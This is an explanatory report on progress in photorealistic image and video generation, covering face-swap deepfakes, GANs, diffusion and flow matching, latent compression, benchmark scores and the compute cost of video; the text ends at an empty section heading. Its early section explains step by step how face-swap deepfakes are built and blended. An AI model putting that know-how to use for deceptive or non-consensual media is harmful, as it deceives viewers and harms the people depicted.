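# Photorealistic Image and Video Generation: Progress, Obstacles and Forecasts

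## What counts as photorealistic and coherent

Photorealistic image and video generation is the use of trained computer models to make images and videos that look as if a camera recorded them. In the strict sense, a generated image or video is photorealistic when viewers cannot reliably tell it from a photograph or filmed footage. Whether it meets this standard can depend on who is looking, for how long, and on what size of screen.

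### Pixels, frames and models

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel usually holds three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue. Resolution is the size of the grid. A 1024 by 1024 picture has 1,048,576 pixels, or a little over three million numbers. A video is a series of still pictures, called frames, shown fast enough to look like motion. The frame rate is typically 24, 25 or 30 frames a second. At 1280 by 720, a common high-definition size, each frame has 921,600 pixels. Five seconds of this video at 24 frames a second has 120 frames and about 330 million numbers, and each frame has to be consistent with the frames before and after it.

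A generative model is a program that makes new examples of a kind of thing after training on many existing ones. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) describes such methods as ones that "produce novel samples from high-dimensional data distributions". For images, the dimensions are the numbers that encode the picture, about three million for a one-megapixel color image. Nearly all the ways to fill in those numbers look like television static, and only a minute share look like photographs. Training adjusts the model until its output falls within that share, ideally without copying any one training picture. Most image generators start from random noise, so each run gives a different result. The two main families, adversarial networks and diffusion models, differ in how they turn the noise into a picture.

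Video must also be spatiotemporally consistent, meaning that objects, people, lighting and layout stay the same, or change plausibly, across the frame and over time. Researchers often measure only part of this. *Video-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for video generators, for example, has a five-point scale for how well colour, texture, shapes and positions carry over from one frame to the next. A video can get the top mark only if a viewer sees no flicker or sudden change.

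### How a face swap works

The fake videos that first drew wide public attention were face swaps, which took a shortcut to meeting this requirement by replacing only the face in real footage. A script for making pornographic face swaps appeared in autumn 2017. No academic paper had presented the method before *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) described it step by step.

To put person B's face into footage of person A, a forger first collects pictures of both faces, cropped and turned to a standard position. The forger then trains two autoencoders, one for each person. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. The original version compressed a face of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, to 1,024. Training penalises the difference between the rebuilt face and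 the original.

The trick is that the two autoencoders share one encoder, while each person has a separate decoder. Because the encoder has to serve both faces, its 1,024 numbers tend to carry what varies in either of them, such as expression, head position and lighting. Each decoder supplies the fixed shapes and details of one person. To make the swap, the forger encodes a frame of A and decodes it with B's decoder:

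$$\text{swapped face} = D_B(E(x_A))$$

Here $x_A$ is A's face in the frame, $E$ is the shared encoder, and $D_B$ is the decoder for B. The decoder outputs B's face with A's expression and lighting. The forger merges this face back into the frame and repeats the process for the rest of the clip.

Afchar and colleagues offer this division of labour between encoder and decoders as an intuition, and it is sensitive to the length of the code. A short code loses fine detail, so the face looks blurred. A longer code keeps the detail but also preserves A's facial shape, so the result begins to look like A again.

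Much of the skill in face-swapping lies outside the neural networks. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020), the paper on a widely used face-swapping program, divides the work into extraction, training and conversion. During extraction, the software finds the face, locates landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, can smooth their positions across frames, and masks out hair, fingers or glasses. During conversion, it puts the new face in the original's position, matches the skin colour, blends the edge and sharpens the result. According to Anderson's *The Limited Future Of Deepfakes*, practitioners in 2021 typically used 5,000 to 10,000 face images, sometimes trained for weeks, and made repairs by hand, frame by frame, where the masks failed.

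The early method also had to be retrained for every pair of people. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes later methods that do not. SimSwap, for example, takes a numerical summary of B's identity from a face-recognition network and feeds it into a general-purpose generator. The newest systems use diffusion models. All these methods take identity from one person and pose, expression, lighting and background from footage of the other.

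### What a face swap borrows

In a face swap, a camera has already recorded the body, the room, the shadows and nearly all of the motion, which are consistent because they were real. The best-known example of 2021, made by the visual-effects artist Chris Ume with the Tom Cruise impersonator Miles Fisher, drew more than 11 million views. The faults Anderson found in it were all on or around the face: an unnaturally smooth band below the hairline, a break along the jaw, and errors in the mask as the sunglasses came off.

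A small rating study points the same way. For *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a collection of generated close-up videos of people talking, 30 participants rated muted clips from four datasets. An old face-swap collection did relatively well, which *FairTalking-Bench* attributes to the clips' authentic backgrounds and small altered area, which hide faults. The study did not test that explanation separately, but it fits how the clips were made.

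In fully synthetic video, by contrast, a model generates every pixel, including the body and the room, from a text description or a starting image. A starting image makes the task somewhat easier by showing the person, the light and the layout, but the model must still generate all the motion. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line between older test collections, whose alterations are largely limited to faces and facial motion, and its own five-second clips of public speakers, which seven recent generators made whole. Viewers recognized barely half of those clips as fake.

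Generating a whole frame is much harder than swapping a face, but it helps realism by avoiding the seam where new pixels meet old ones. *Generative Deepfake Videos in the Foundation-Model Era* (Raza, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists blending boundaries and flicker among the traces that early detection software relied on and that recent generators remove. In *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, Lyu (2026), who researches deepfakes, writes that the old warping around eyes and jawlines has also gone, and credits models designed specifically for consistency over time.

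Most writers, including Croitoru, Hîji and colleagues (2024) in *Deepfake Media Generation and Detection in the Generative AI Era*, use "deepfake" for media that AI tools have either altered or "generated from scratch". A report that deepfakes fooled people in a given year is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone could yet generate a whole scene. In 2021, Anderson expected face swapping to stall, but thought that the synthesis of entire people, then far more rudimentary, might one day remove the need for "body donors".

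### Five levels of claim

Even when the video is fully synthetic, "realistic" can stand for achievements that lie years apart. It helps to number them.

1. One convincing frame. A single generated still passes for a photograph.
2. A convincing five-second clip. Nothing flickers or changes shape, and the motion looks natural to an ordinary viewer.
3. A clip that obeys physics. Things fall, pour, collide and break as they would in front of a camera.
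4. Minutes with stable people and places. A woman who walks out of the shot and comes back has the same face and coat, and the room has the same furniture.
5. A whole film from one prompt. A single request yields a feature-length work with a story, recurring characters and sound.

A face swap generates only the face, so it doesn't count as evidence for level 2 or above. The altered film can seem to reach level 4 because its sets and its actors' bodies stay consistent for two hours, but these come from the original footage.

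Level 2 is stricter than level 1 because a model could make 120 excellent frames that do not belong together. Level 3 is stricter still because a clip can look real without moving as real objects would. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) compared generated clips with films of real experiments and found that the physical understanding of six generators of the time, including OpenAI's Sora, was "severely limited, and unrelated to visual realism". *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) later audited that test and refined 57.6% of its samples, after which the ranking of six models changed moderately. The audit is a reason to distrust fine comparisons between models, but it does not undermine the distinction between looking real and behaving physically.

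*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that is useful for level 4. It separates temporal coherence, which concerns how much neighbouring frames differ, from consistency of the depicted world, which includes identities, relations between objects, and physical and causal constraints. If a cup turns into a bowl over the course of a minute, each frame closely resembles the last, so the clip is temporally coherent even though the world it shows is impossible. In a real interview, the frames on either side of a cut between two cameras look nothing alike, although the world has not changed. A score for smoothness between frames therefore cannot establish level 4. Length also affects the choice of method. Tianwei Yin, one of the developers of the video generator CausVid, explains in Scientific American's *AI Video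 Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* that generating frame by frame, instead of all at once, keeps the computation at each step small and lets a video run much longer.

Forecasters have written the clearest definitions of level 5. Manifold, a prediction-market site, asks whether any AI will make such a film by early 2028, such as a 120-minute crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars that is "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film". For the same question, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, specifies a film of at least 90 minutes with a coherent narrative, consistent characters and sound. Neither definition requires the film to pass a full Turing test, meaning that nobody could tell it from human work. Level 5 therefore requires much more than level 2 in length and story, but slightly less in realism.

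A film can be long even when it is assembled from short level 2 clips. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, a hobbyist's account of using language models to produce one, gives costs that imply a running time of about 108 minutes. The video generator could make only clips of 4 to 12 seconds, and about seven seconds of footage went unused for every second kept in the film.

A model can also meet a higher level while failing a lower one. For example, it might keep a kitchen and its cook looking the same for ten minutes (level 4) but show the water pouring wrongly (a failure at level 3).

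### Why 1024 by 1024 became a landmark

The usual image size for Level 1, 1024 by 1024, comes from work on faces. Karras and colleagues generated varied faces at that size in 2017. Nearly all the public image collections then used for this kind of model ranged from 32 to 480 pixels on a side, so the team first had to prepare 30,000 celebrity photographs at the larger size. They showed bedrooms and other scenes at only 256 by 256 and wrote of "a long way to true photorealism", though they thought convincing faces might be within reach. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) improved the faces with a new design and a more varied set of 70,000 photographs, again aligned and cropped. Alignment makes the task much easier because it puts the eyes and mouth in nearly the same place in every photograph, so the model has one layout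 to learn, whereas varied scenes have many. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) reached 512 by 512 with a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object. The model did well on dogs, which are mostly texture, and badly on crowds and unaligned faces. The first 1024 by 1024 images from a model trained on data of ImageNet's scale were not reported until 2022, in *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger).

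The landmark was a real achievement, but only for still images of one subject in one pose. A high pixel count doesn't make an image realistic, since a model can draw a hand with six fingers at any resolution.

### The kinds of evidence

Builders' experiments change one part of a model and measure the effect, so they can show what causes an improvement, mostly at levels 2 and 4. However, the builders choose the test clips and the rival models. Automatic scores can be computed repeatably for thousands of clips with little effort, but their usefulness depends on how well they agree with human judgement. Physics tests check level 3 directly. Only tests on human viewers measure photorealism itself, and each result applies to the particular clips, viewers and models tested. Released systems show what customers can get, at what length and price, but companies select successful clips for their showreels.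 Expert surveys and prediction markets record what people expected and when. Once the forecast date has passed, they also show how well those people judged the pace of progress. Their answers depend heavily on the resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question, because a forecast about "realistic video" could concern any of the five levels.

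## How a still image of 1024 by 1024 pixels is generated

The first models to reach 1024 by 1024 pixels turned random numbers into a picture in a single pass through a neural network. Most current models start with a grid of noise and remove the noise over several passes, often dozens. They usually work on a compressed version of the picture, because processing the full picture's three million numbers directly takes a lot of computation.

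### Adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the single-pass method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the training collection. Both networks train on the same quantity:

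$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a training picture and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many examples. The first term is largest when $D$ gives real pictures a probability near 1, and the second is largest when $D$ gives generated pictures a probability near 0. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise the total and adjusting $G$ to lower it. Because the discriminator is a neural network, the training program can calculate how to change each pixel of a generated picture to raise $D$'s output, and it uses this to correct the generator.

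For any given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{data}/(p_{data}+p_g)$ when shown a picture, where $p_{data}$ and $p_g$ are the picture's probability densities among real and generated pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that with networks of unlimited capacity, the contest between generator and discriminator has one solution, in which generated pictures have the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs ½ for every picture. They acknowledged that the proof does not cover networks of limited size.

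Two things go wrong in practice. Early in training, the generated pictures are so poor that $D$ rejects them with near certainty, so the second term goes flat and $G$ gets almost no guidance. The usual fix is to train $G$ to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. The second problem, loss of variety, is harder to fix. The generator's part of the formula contains only its own pictures, so $G$ is not directly penalized for leaving out some kind of training picture, and it may turn many different values of $z$ into nearly the same image. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario", and later researchers call it mode collapse.

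Large images make training harder still, because more pixels give the discriminator more ways to tell real images from generated ones, and limited memory means fewer images fit in each training step. In 2017, Karras and colleagues addressed this by starting with images of 4 by 4 pixels and doubling the width and height eight times. Each doubling added layers to both networks. The program gradually blended in the new layers' output over 800,000 training images, then trained on another 800,000 before the next doubling. The networks could therefore learn coarse structure, such as the rough position of a head, well before fine detail such as skin.

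The team tested its changes one at a time, in an ablation. It measured the distance between small patches of real and generated faces at 128 by 128 pixels, where lower is better. Growing the networks reduced the distance from 9.28 to 4.28. Large images require fewer pictures per step, and going from 64 to 16 raised the distance to 46.23. Four further changes were needed to bring it down to 3.56. At full size, the growing networks processed 6.4 million training images in 96 hours. The team estimated by extrapolation that networks of fixed size would have taken about 520 hours.

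### Why aligned faces came first

StyleGAN, which Karras and colleagues presented in 2018, changed how the random numbers enter the generator. A small network first converts $z$ into a second list, $w$. The picture starts as the same 4 by 4 grid every time, and $w$ sets the strength of the features at each layer. Fresh noise at every layer adds random detail, and changing only the noise moved individual hairs but left the person the same. Copying the settings of the coarsest layers (4 to 8 pixels across) from one face to another transferred pose, face shape and glasses. The middle layers transferred finer facial features, and the layers from 64 pixels up transferred mainly colour and texture.

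On the collection of 70,000 faces, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) fell from 8.04 to 4.40. FID is an automatic score of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Most of the improvement came from longer training, smoother resizing and other tuning, which had lowered the score to 5.25 before the new design was introduced.

The same generator scored 2.65 on bedrooms and 8.53 on cats, both at 256 by 256. Scores on different collections are only loosely comparable, but the team attributed the worse score on cats to how much the images vary in pose, distance from the camera and background. A later version, StyleGAN3, did much worse on ImageNet, scoring 53.57 at only 128 by 128 in a short training run.

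Sauer and colleagues found that the training method was mostly to blame for the poor results on varied scenes, though many researchers had suspected that the design was too rigid. They kept the StyleGAN3 generator and brought the score down to 12.24 on the same training budget. The largest improvement, to 22.98, came from two changes made together. The discriminators used a network already trained to recognize objects to judge pictures, and $z$ shrank from 512 numbers to 64. Adding a second recognition network of a different type took the score from 19.51 to 12.43. The experiment also showed mode collapse. At one stage, the model scored 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the real variety it covered, and better information about each class of object raised this to 0.15.

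This result came in 2022, when diffusion models had already overtaken GANs on ImageNet. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, had reported in March 2021 that people had a hard time telling synthetic from real output "for some constrained applications", a description that fits aligned faces well.

### Diffusion and flow matching

To train a diffusion model, the program adds a known amount of noise to a real picture, and the network learns to estimate that noise. Unlike a GAN, it doesn't need a second network to compete against. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reported an FID of 4.59 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 and 7.72 at 512 by 512, with better coverage of the data's variety than the best GAN of the time.

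Many recent models use a version called flow matching. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ViBe*, a paper on high-resolution video, set out the equations, which are the same for still images. Let $x_0$ be a training picture, $\epsilon$ a grid of random noise of the same size, and $t$ a number between 0 and 1. The noisy picture is

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ this is the clean picture and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. As $t$ rises, $x_t$ moves along a straight line at the constant rate $\epsilon - x_0$, called the velocity. The network $v_\theta$ sees only $x_t$ and $t$, and training reduces its average squared error in estimating that velocity:

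$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - (\epsilon - x_0)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

For a pixel value of 0.8, a noise value of −0.4 and $t = 0.25$, the noisy value $x_t$ is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the correct answer $v$ is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting $t\,v$ from the noisy value recovers the clean value, $x_0 = x_t - t\,v$ = 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.8. Older diffusion models estimate the noise instead of $v$, and some new ones estimate the clean picture. Given $x_t$ and $t$, any one of the three determines the other two.

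To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and takes small steps back towards $t=0$:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t \; v_\theta(x_t, t)$$

With 50 steps, $\Delta t$ is 0.02.

Generation takes many small steps because a single large one would produce a blur. Many clean pictures could lie behind any noisy one, and a network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible answers. At $t=1$ the input is pure noise, so the best estimate of the velocity is $\epsilon$ minus the average of all the training pictures, and a full step would produce that blurry average. A small step moves the noise slightly towards some pictures and away from others, so the next estimate averages over a narrower set. This repeats until one picture remains. The early steps determine the layout, and the later steps add the fine detail.

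This training has two advantages over a GAN's. The correct answer is known for every example, so there are no competing networks to keep in balance. Every training picture also contributes to the loss, so a model that ignored some kinds of picture would have a higher loss. That probably explains much of the better coverage that Dhariwal and Nichol measured.

This process is slow because each step is a full pass through a large network. Developers reduce the number of steps by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the results of a slower "teacher". The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026), on an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a reduction from 40 steps to 4. The method adds noise to the student's pictures and compares two estimates of how to remove it, one from the teacher and one from a network trained on the student's own output.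 Training uses the difference to adjust the student so that its pictures collectively become more like the teacher's. The report calls the results visually comparable, but its evidence is a set of example pictures chosen by the developers, with no measured comparison.

*HiDream-O1-Image* (HiDream.ai, 2026) describes a smaller reduction for another recent model, from about 50 steps to 28. Its distillation adds adversarial training to the diffusion model, using a discriminator that compares the student's images with real ones to keep them sharp.

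### From a prompt to a picture

To guide what the model draws, Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a separate language-and-vision model to convert the prompt into a series of lists of numbers. The program joins these to the lists that represent the noisy picture and feeds the combined series to a transformer, a type of network in which every item can use information from every other item. The word "red" can therefore affect the part of the picture that will become a coat. The model learns to connect words with images from captioned pictures. Other AI models now write many of these captions because the text that accompanies pictures on the web often describes little of what they show.

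Both 2026 models also rewrite the prompt before generating the image. A language model expands a short request into a long description of layout, lighting and materials. Qwen's team trained its rewriter by removing details from long descriptions to imitate casual requests, then teaching the model to restore them. When a user types one line, the image is generated from a much longer text, which matters when judging how well a generator "understands" requests.

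Conditioning on a prompt is often not enough by itself, because the model follows it too loosely. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs* dealt with this by using a separate image classifier to push each step towards the desired class. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) removed the need for the classifier. During training, the program leaves out the caption for a small share of examples, 10% in Qwen-Image-2.0, so that the same network learns to work both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation it makes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

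$$\hat{v} = v_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\left[\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - v_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\,\right]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, and $s$ is the guidance strength. If $s=1$, the formula gives the ordinary estimate with the prompt. Suppose the estimate for one number in the picture is −0.5 without the prompt and −0.7 with it. At $s=4$ the program uses −0.5 + 4 × (−0.2) = −1.3, which is well below both estimates.

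Guidance makes pictures match the prompt more closely and look cleaner, but it also makes them less varied. It doubles the number of passes, so a 40-step model makes 80 per picture. Guidance can have a large effect even in very good models. In *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), a related form of guidance lowered the reference model's FID on ImageNet from 1.53 to 1.08.

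### Working on a compressed picture

A colour picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels holds 1024 × 1024 × 3 = 3,145,728 numbers. If the picture were divided into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, a transformer would have to process 262,144 blocks. Attention, the transformer's central operation, compares every block with every other, so each layer would make about 69 billion comparisons at every step.

Latent diffusion avoids most of this. An autoencoder, the kind of network that face swaps use to compress and rebuild images, first shrinks the picture eightfold on each side, to a grid of 128 by 128 cells. A typical autoencoder keeps 16 numbers per cell, or 262,144 in all, a twelfth as many as in the original. The transformer processes this compressed picture, called the latent, as 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. Each token is a patch of 2 by 2 cells and represents 16 by 16 pixels. Attention now needs about 17 million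 comparisons per layer, 4,096 times fewer than before.

Developers train the autoencoder first and then freeze it. The diffusion model learns only from latents, and the decoder converts the model's finished latent into pixels. Even a very good diffusion model therefore cannot properly render detail that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* measures the loss by compressing and rebuilding real images with the new model's autoencoder and its predecessor's. The older one compresses eightfold per side with 16 numbers per cell. The new one compresses sixteenfold with 64 numbers per cell, which keeps the total the same but allows fewer tokens. The report scores the match between rebuilt and original images in decibels, where higher is better. Both autoencoders scored 33.42 on ImageNet photographs, but on images full of small text the score fell from 36.63 to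 32.81, which corresponds to roughly 2.4 times the squared error. The new autoencoder still scored higher than the three other sixteenfold ones in the comparison, and it had been trained on a large set of documents, slides and posters to reproduce text well.

Storing more numbers in each cell of the latent can preserve more detail, but it makes the latent harder for the diffusion model to learn. Developers therefore have to balance compression, accurate reconstruction and ease of learning. Qwen's team made the latent easier to learn by training the autoencoder to match features from a model that recognizes what a picture contains. The team enforced this match strongly at first, then relaxed it to recover detail.

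Other 2026 experiments suggest that latents can be compressed further. *KVAE* tested several autoencoders with a generator of two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and found that higher compression made training converge faster, though only at 384 by 256 pixels. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders* reduced its latents fourfold with almost no change in FID (1.09 against 1.08), but at 256 by 256 pixels, where there is little fine detail to lose.

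*DC-SAE* (2026) generated images of 1024 by 1024 pixels with 32-fold compression per side, which leaves a grid of 32 by 32 cells. On GenEval, a test of whether the right objects appear in the right arrangement, its generator scored 0.84, ahead of two rivals with other high-compression autoencoders by 0.12 and 0.25. On a test with longer prompts, it scored slightly below one of them, 86.0 to 87.1. Neither test closely measures fine texture, which one would expect such heavy compression to harm.

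The opposite approach is to use no latent at all. HiDream-O1-Image works directly on patches of pixels, and its builders credit this for its accurate lettering. The explanation is reasonable, since compression can lose the detail in small text, but they did not test it separately, and the model also differs from its rivals in its text processing, training data and rewards. On a test of long English texts it scored 0.979, while FLUX.2, which uses latents, scored 0.963. Models that work in pixels often struggle to keep distant parts of a picture consistent, as *HiDream-O1-Image* acknowledges, so the builders added two training losses that compare the overall appearance and content of pictures, not just their pixels.

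Voters do not clearly prefer either approach. In spring 2026, Qwen-Image-2.0 ranked ninth on one public leaderboard based on blind votes, and HiDream-O1-Image debuted at eighth on another.

### Three routes to a larger picture

Builders can train a model at the full size, make a small picture and enlarge it, or assemble a large picture from pieces.

The standard way to generate 1024 by 1024 images is now to train the model at that full size. Training still starts on smaller images, as it did for Karras and colleagues in 2017, although a transformer needs only more tokens, not new layers, to handle larger ones. Small images take less compute to train on, so the model can learn what things look like from a very large number of them. Qwen-Image-2.0 trained for 700,000 steps at 256 and 512 pixels per side, then for 250,000 at sizes from 512 to 2048, and for a final 10,000 on hand-picked images.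 HiDream-O1-Image trained at 512, then 1024, then 2048.

Training images are also chosen more strictly. For the 1024-pixel stage, Qwen's team added filters to remove images that were blurred, unattractive or heavily compressed. A generator learns to reproduce the flaws in its training data, and flaws too small to see in a thumbnail are obvious at full size.

Quality drops when a picture is larger than the model has learned to make. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* lists repeated textures, inconsistent lighting and lost detail as common faults of current models at about 2,000 pixels per side or more, even when the software accepts the request. According to *PixVerve* (2026), most text-to-image models remain limited to about 1024 by 1024 pixels. *PixVerve* aims to extend native training towards 100 megapixels. With eightfold compression and 2 by 2 patches, a square picture of that size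 would have about 390,000 tokens, and attention would need about 9,000 times as many comparisons as for a 1024 by 1024 picture.

Cascaded upsampling takes less compute. One model generates a small image, and a second enlarges it and adds detail. Dhariwal and Nichol used this method to cut the FID at 512 by 512 pixels from 7.72 to 3.85. The split is sensible because the first model can handle composition and the second can handle surfaces.

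The typical fault of this route is invented texture. In going from 256 to 1024 pixels per side, the second model has to produce sixteen pixels for every one it receives, and it fills them with whatever usually appears in such places. This hardly matters for skin or grass, because nobody knows where each pore or blade should be. But a distant shop sign that was a grey smudge in the small picture may turn into crisp marks that resemble letters and spell nothing. The training encourages this because the model can only learn which details are likely. In ViBe's version, the program blurs a training example by shrinking and enlarging it, and the model learns to restore what was lost.

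Tiling produces a large image by running a model at the size it was trained on. The program divides the large canvas into overlapping tiles, removes noise from each, and blends the overlaps. This keeps memory use low, but each tile gets the same prompt, and the model has little information about the image outside that tile. A prompt for a dog in a park may therefore produce a dog in several tiles.

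Running an older model on a larger canvas causes similar trouble. Wu, Cheng and colleagues explain that earlier diffusion models used a U-Net, a network in which each point draws mainly on its surroundings. On an oversized canvas, those surroundings cover too little of the scene, and patterns repeat. Researchers reduced the problem by widening the area that each point draws on and by combining local patches with a view of the whole. Transformers are better at keeping one layout because their attention covers the entire picture. ViBe combines local and global attention by having each token attend to its neighbours in full detail and to a coarse summary of everything else.

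### Which old faults remain

For years, people recognized generated pictures by the wrong number of fingers, meaningless lettering, and miscounted or misplaced objects. GenEval measures counting and placement with simple prompts, and *HiDream-O1-Image* reports scores for several generations of models. Each score is the share of pictures that passed, and "attributes" means giving the right colour to the right object.

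| Model | Two objects | Counting | Position | Attributes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| FLUX.1 [Dev] | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| SD3.5 Large | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Pro | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

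The first three models date from 2024 or earlier, Qwen-Image from 2025 and the last two from 2026. Position has improved most. PixArt nearly always failed when asked to put one object to the left of another, and recent models nearly always succeed. Counting has improved less. The 2025 model has the best counting score in the table, and Google's Nano Banana 2.0, not shown, scored only 0.71, below FLUX.1. About one picture in five still shows an object in the wrong colour. HiDream's builders chose the comparison and their own model ranks first, so small differences between the 2026 models mean little, but the gap between the early and recent models is too wide for that to explain.

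Model size does not seem to be what limits these scores. The 8-billion-parameter version of HiDream-O1-Image scored 0.90 overall on GenEval, and the version with more than 200 billion parameters scored only 0.92, although its counting score was 0.85, up from 0.79. The test may now be too easy to show what else the larger model can do.

Text rendering has changed even more. On a test that asks for words in several places in one picture, FLUX.1 got 61% of words right with two places and 43% with five. HiDream's larger model got 91% and 92%, so adding more places no longer lowers accuracy. On long Chinese texts, FLUX.1 scored almost zero and GPT Image 2 scored 0.961. The best model still gets about one word in thirteen wrong on the first test, which is enough to spoil a poster. Qwen's developers report that as the text grows longer, current models distort characters, drop some of them and eventually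 lose the layout. In their example pictures, GPT Image 2 produces legible headings but gibberish in the small print, though they selected those examples to show their own model at its best.

Part of the improvement comes from training aimed at these faults. After ordinary training, both teams generate pictures with the model, score them with reward models and adjust the generator towards higher scores. One of HiDream's rewards measures whether software can read the lettering correctly. One of Qwen's scores portraits on plausible anatomy, facial proportions and the texture of skin and hair. The Qwen team reports that this training made the pictures more realistic, but again supports this only with examples.

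Hands are the hardest fault to assess because none of these tests counts fingers. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports that broken anatomy, garbled text and missing objects used to make weak models easy to rank, but are becoming less common in the best models. The article draws partly on a blind comparison for Everypixel, a company that offers several of the models it tested, in which 13 production professionals made 863 judgements on 48 commercial scenes. It gives no error rate for hands. It does report that GPT Image 2 does less well in some crowded scenes and that the arrangement in Qwen Image 2 can drift when many objects are close together, which the simple GenEval prompts would miss.

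## Why video is harder than still images

Ten seconds of video at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 24 frames a second has 240 frames of 2,073,600 pixels each. With three colour values per pixel, that is about 1.5 billion values, roughly 475 times as many as in a 1024 by 1024 image. The computation needed to generate them grows faster than their number, because the model has to relate the frames to one another. Video also has to meet requirements that don't apply to a single image, and good training examples are harder to prepare.

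### The cost of comparing every moment with every other

Video generators work on latents much as image generators do, but they also compress in time. *Wan* (Wan Team, 2025) describes an open video generator from Alibaba whose autoencoder merges every four frames into one layer of the latent. The first frame gets a layer to itself. Each token still covers 16 by 16 pixels, but now over four frames. A video of $1+T$ frames, each $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, therefore has this many tokens:

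$$N = \left(1+\tfrac{T}{4}\right)\times\tfrac{H}{16}\times\tfrac{W}{16}$$

The ten-second clip has 60 × 68 × 120 = 489,600 tokens, compared with 4,096 for a 1024 by 1024 image. The clip's count excludes the extra first frame and uses a height rounded up to 1,088 so that it is divisible by 16.

In every layer of the transformer, attention updates each token with a weighted sum over all the tokens, which *Where Compute Matters* (2026) writes as

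$$\text{Attn}(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ supplies, and $a_{ij}$ is a weight computed by comparing tokens $i$ and $j$. With $N$ tokens there are $N^2$ weights to compute. The clip has about 120 times as many tokens as the image, so it requires about 14,000 times as many weights.

| | 1024 by 1024 image | 10 seconds of video | 30 seconds of video |
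|---|---|---|---|
| Colour values | 3.1 million | 1.5 billion | 4.5 billion |
| Tokens | 4,096 | 489,600 | 1,468,800 |
| Comparisons per layer | 17 million | 240 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Comparisons relative to the image | 1 | 14,000 | 129,000 |

Total computation rises less steeply, because the rest of the network processes each token separately and its work grows only in proportion to $N$. The Wan team reports that at a million tokens, attention can take up to 95% of training time. If attention and this per-token work accounted for all of that time, attention would take about 7% of it for the image and 90% for the ten-second clip. The clip would then require roughly 1,100 times as much computation as the image, and the 30-second version roughly 9,600 times as much. By this rough estimate, tripling the clip's duration requires more than eight times as much computation.

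Real systems have mostly stayed far below these sizes. Wan's usual clip has 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels, or 75,600 tokens. According to *WaveAlign* (2026), even Wan's small 1.3-billion-parameter version takes over five minutes to make one on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Training Wan's 14-billion-parameter version on a single example of a million tokens would take more than 8 terabytes of memory for intermediate results, about a hundred times what an H100 holds.

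Developers can greatly reduce computation by generating fewer pixels. Halving the height and width cuts the number of tokens to a quarter and the comparisons between them to a sixteenth, the reverse of the growth that *UltraGen* (2025) describes. Developers can also let each token attend only to its neighbours, or generate a long video piece by piece. Both methods limit which parts of the video the model can compare. *Where Compute Matters* warns that purely local attention may lose information about identity, hidden objects and fast motion, all of which make video hard to generate.

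### What a still image never has to get right

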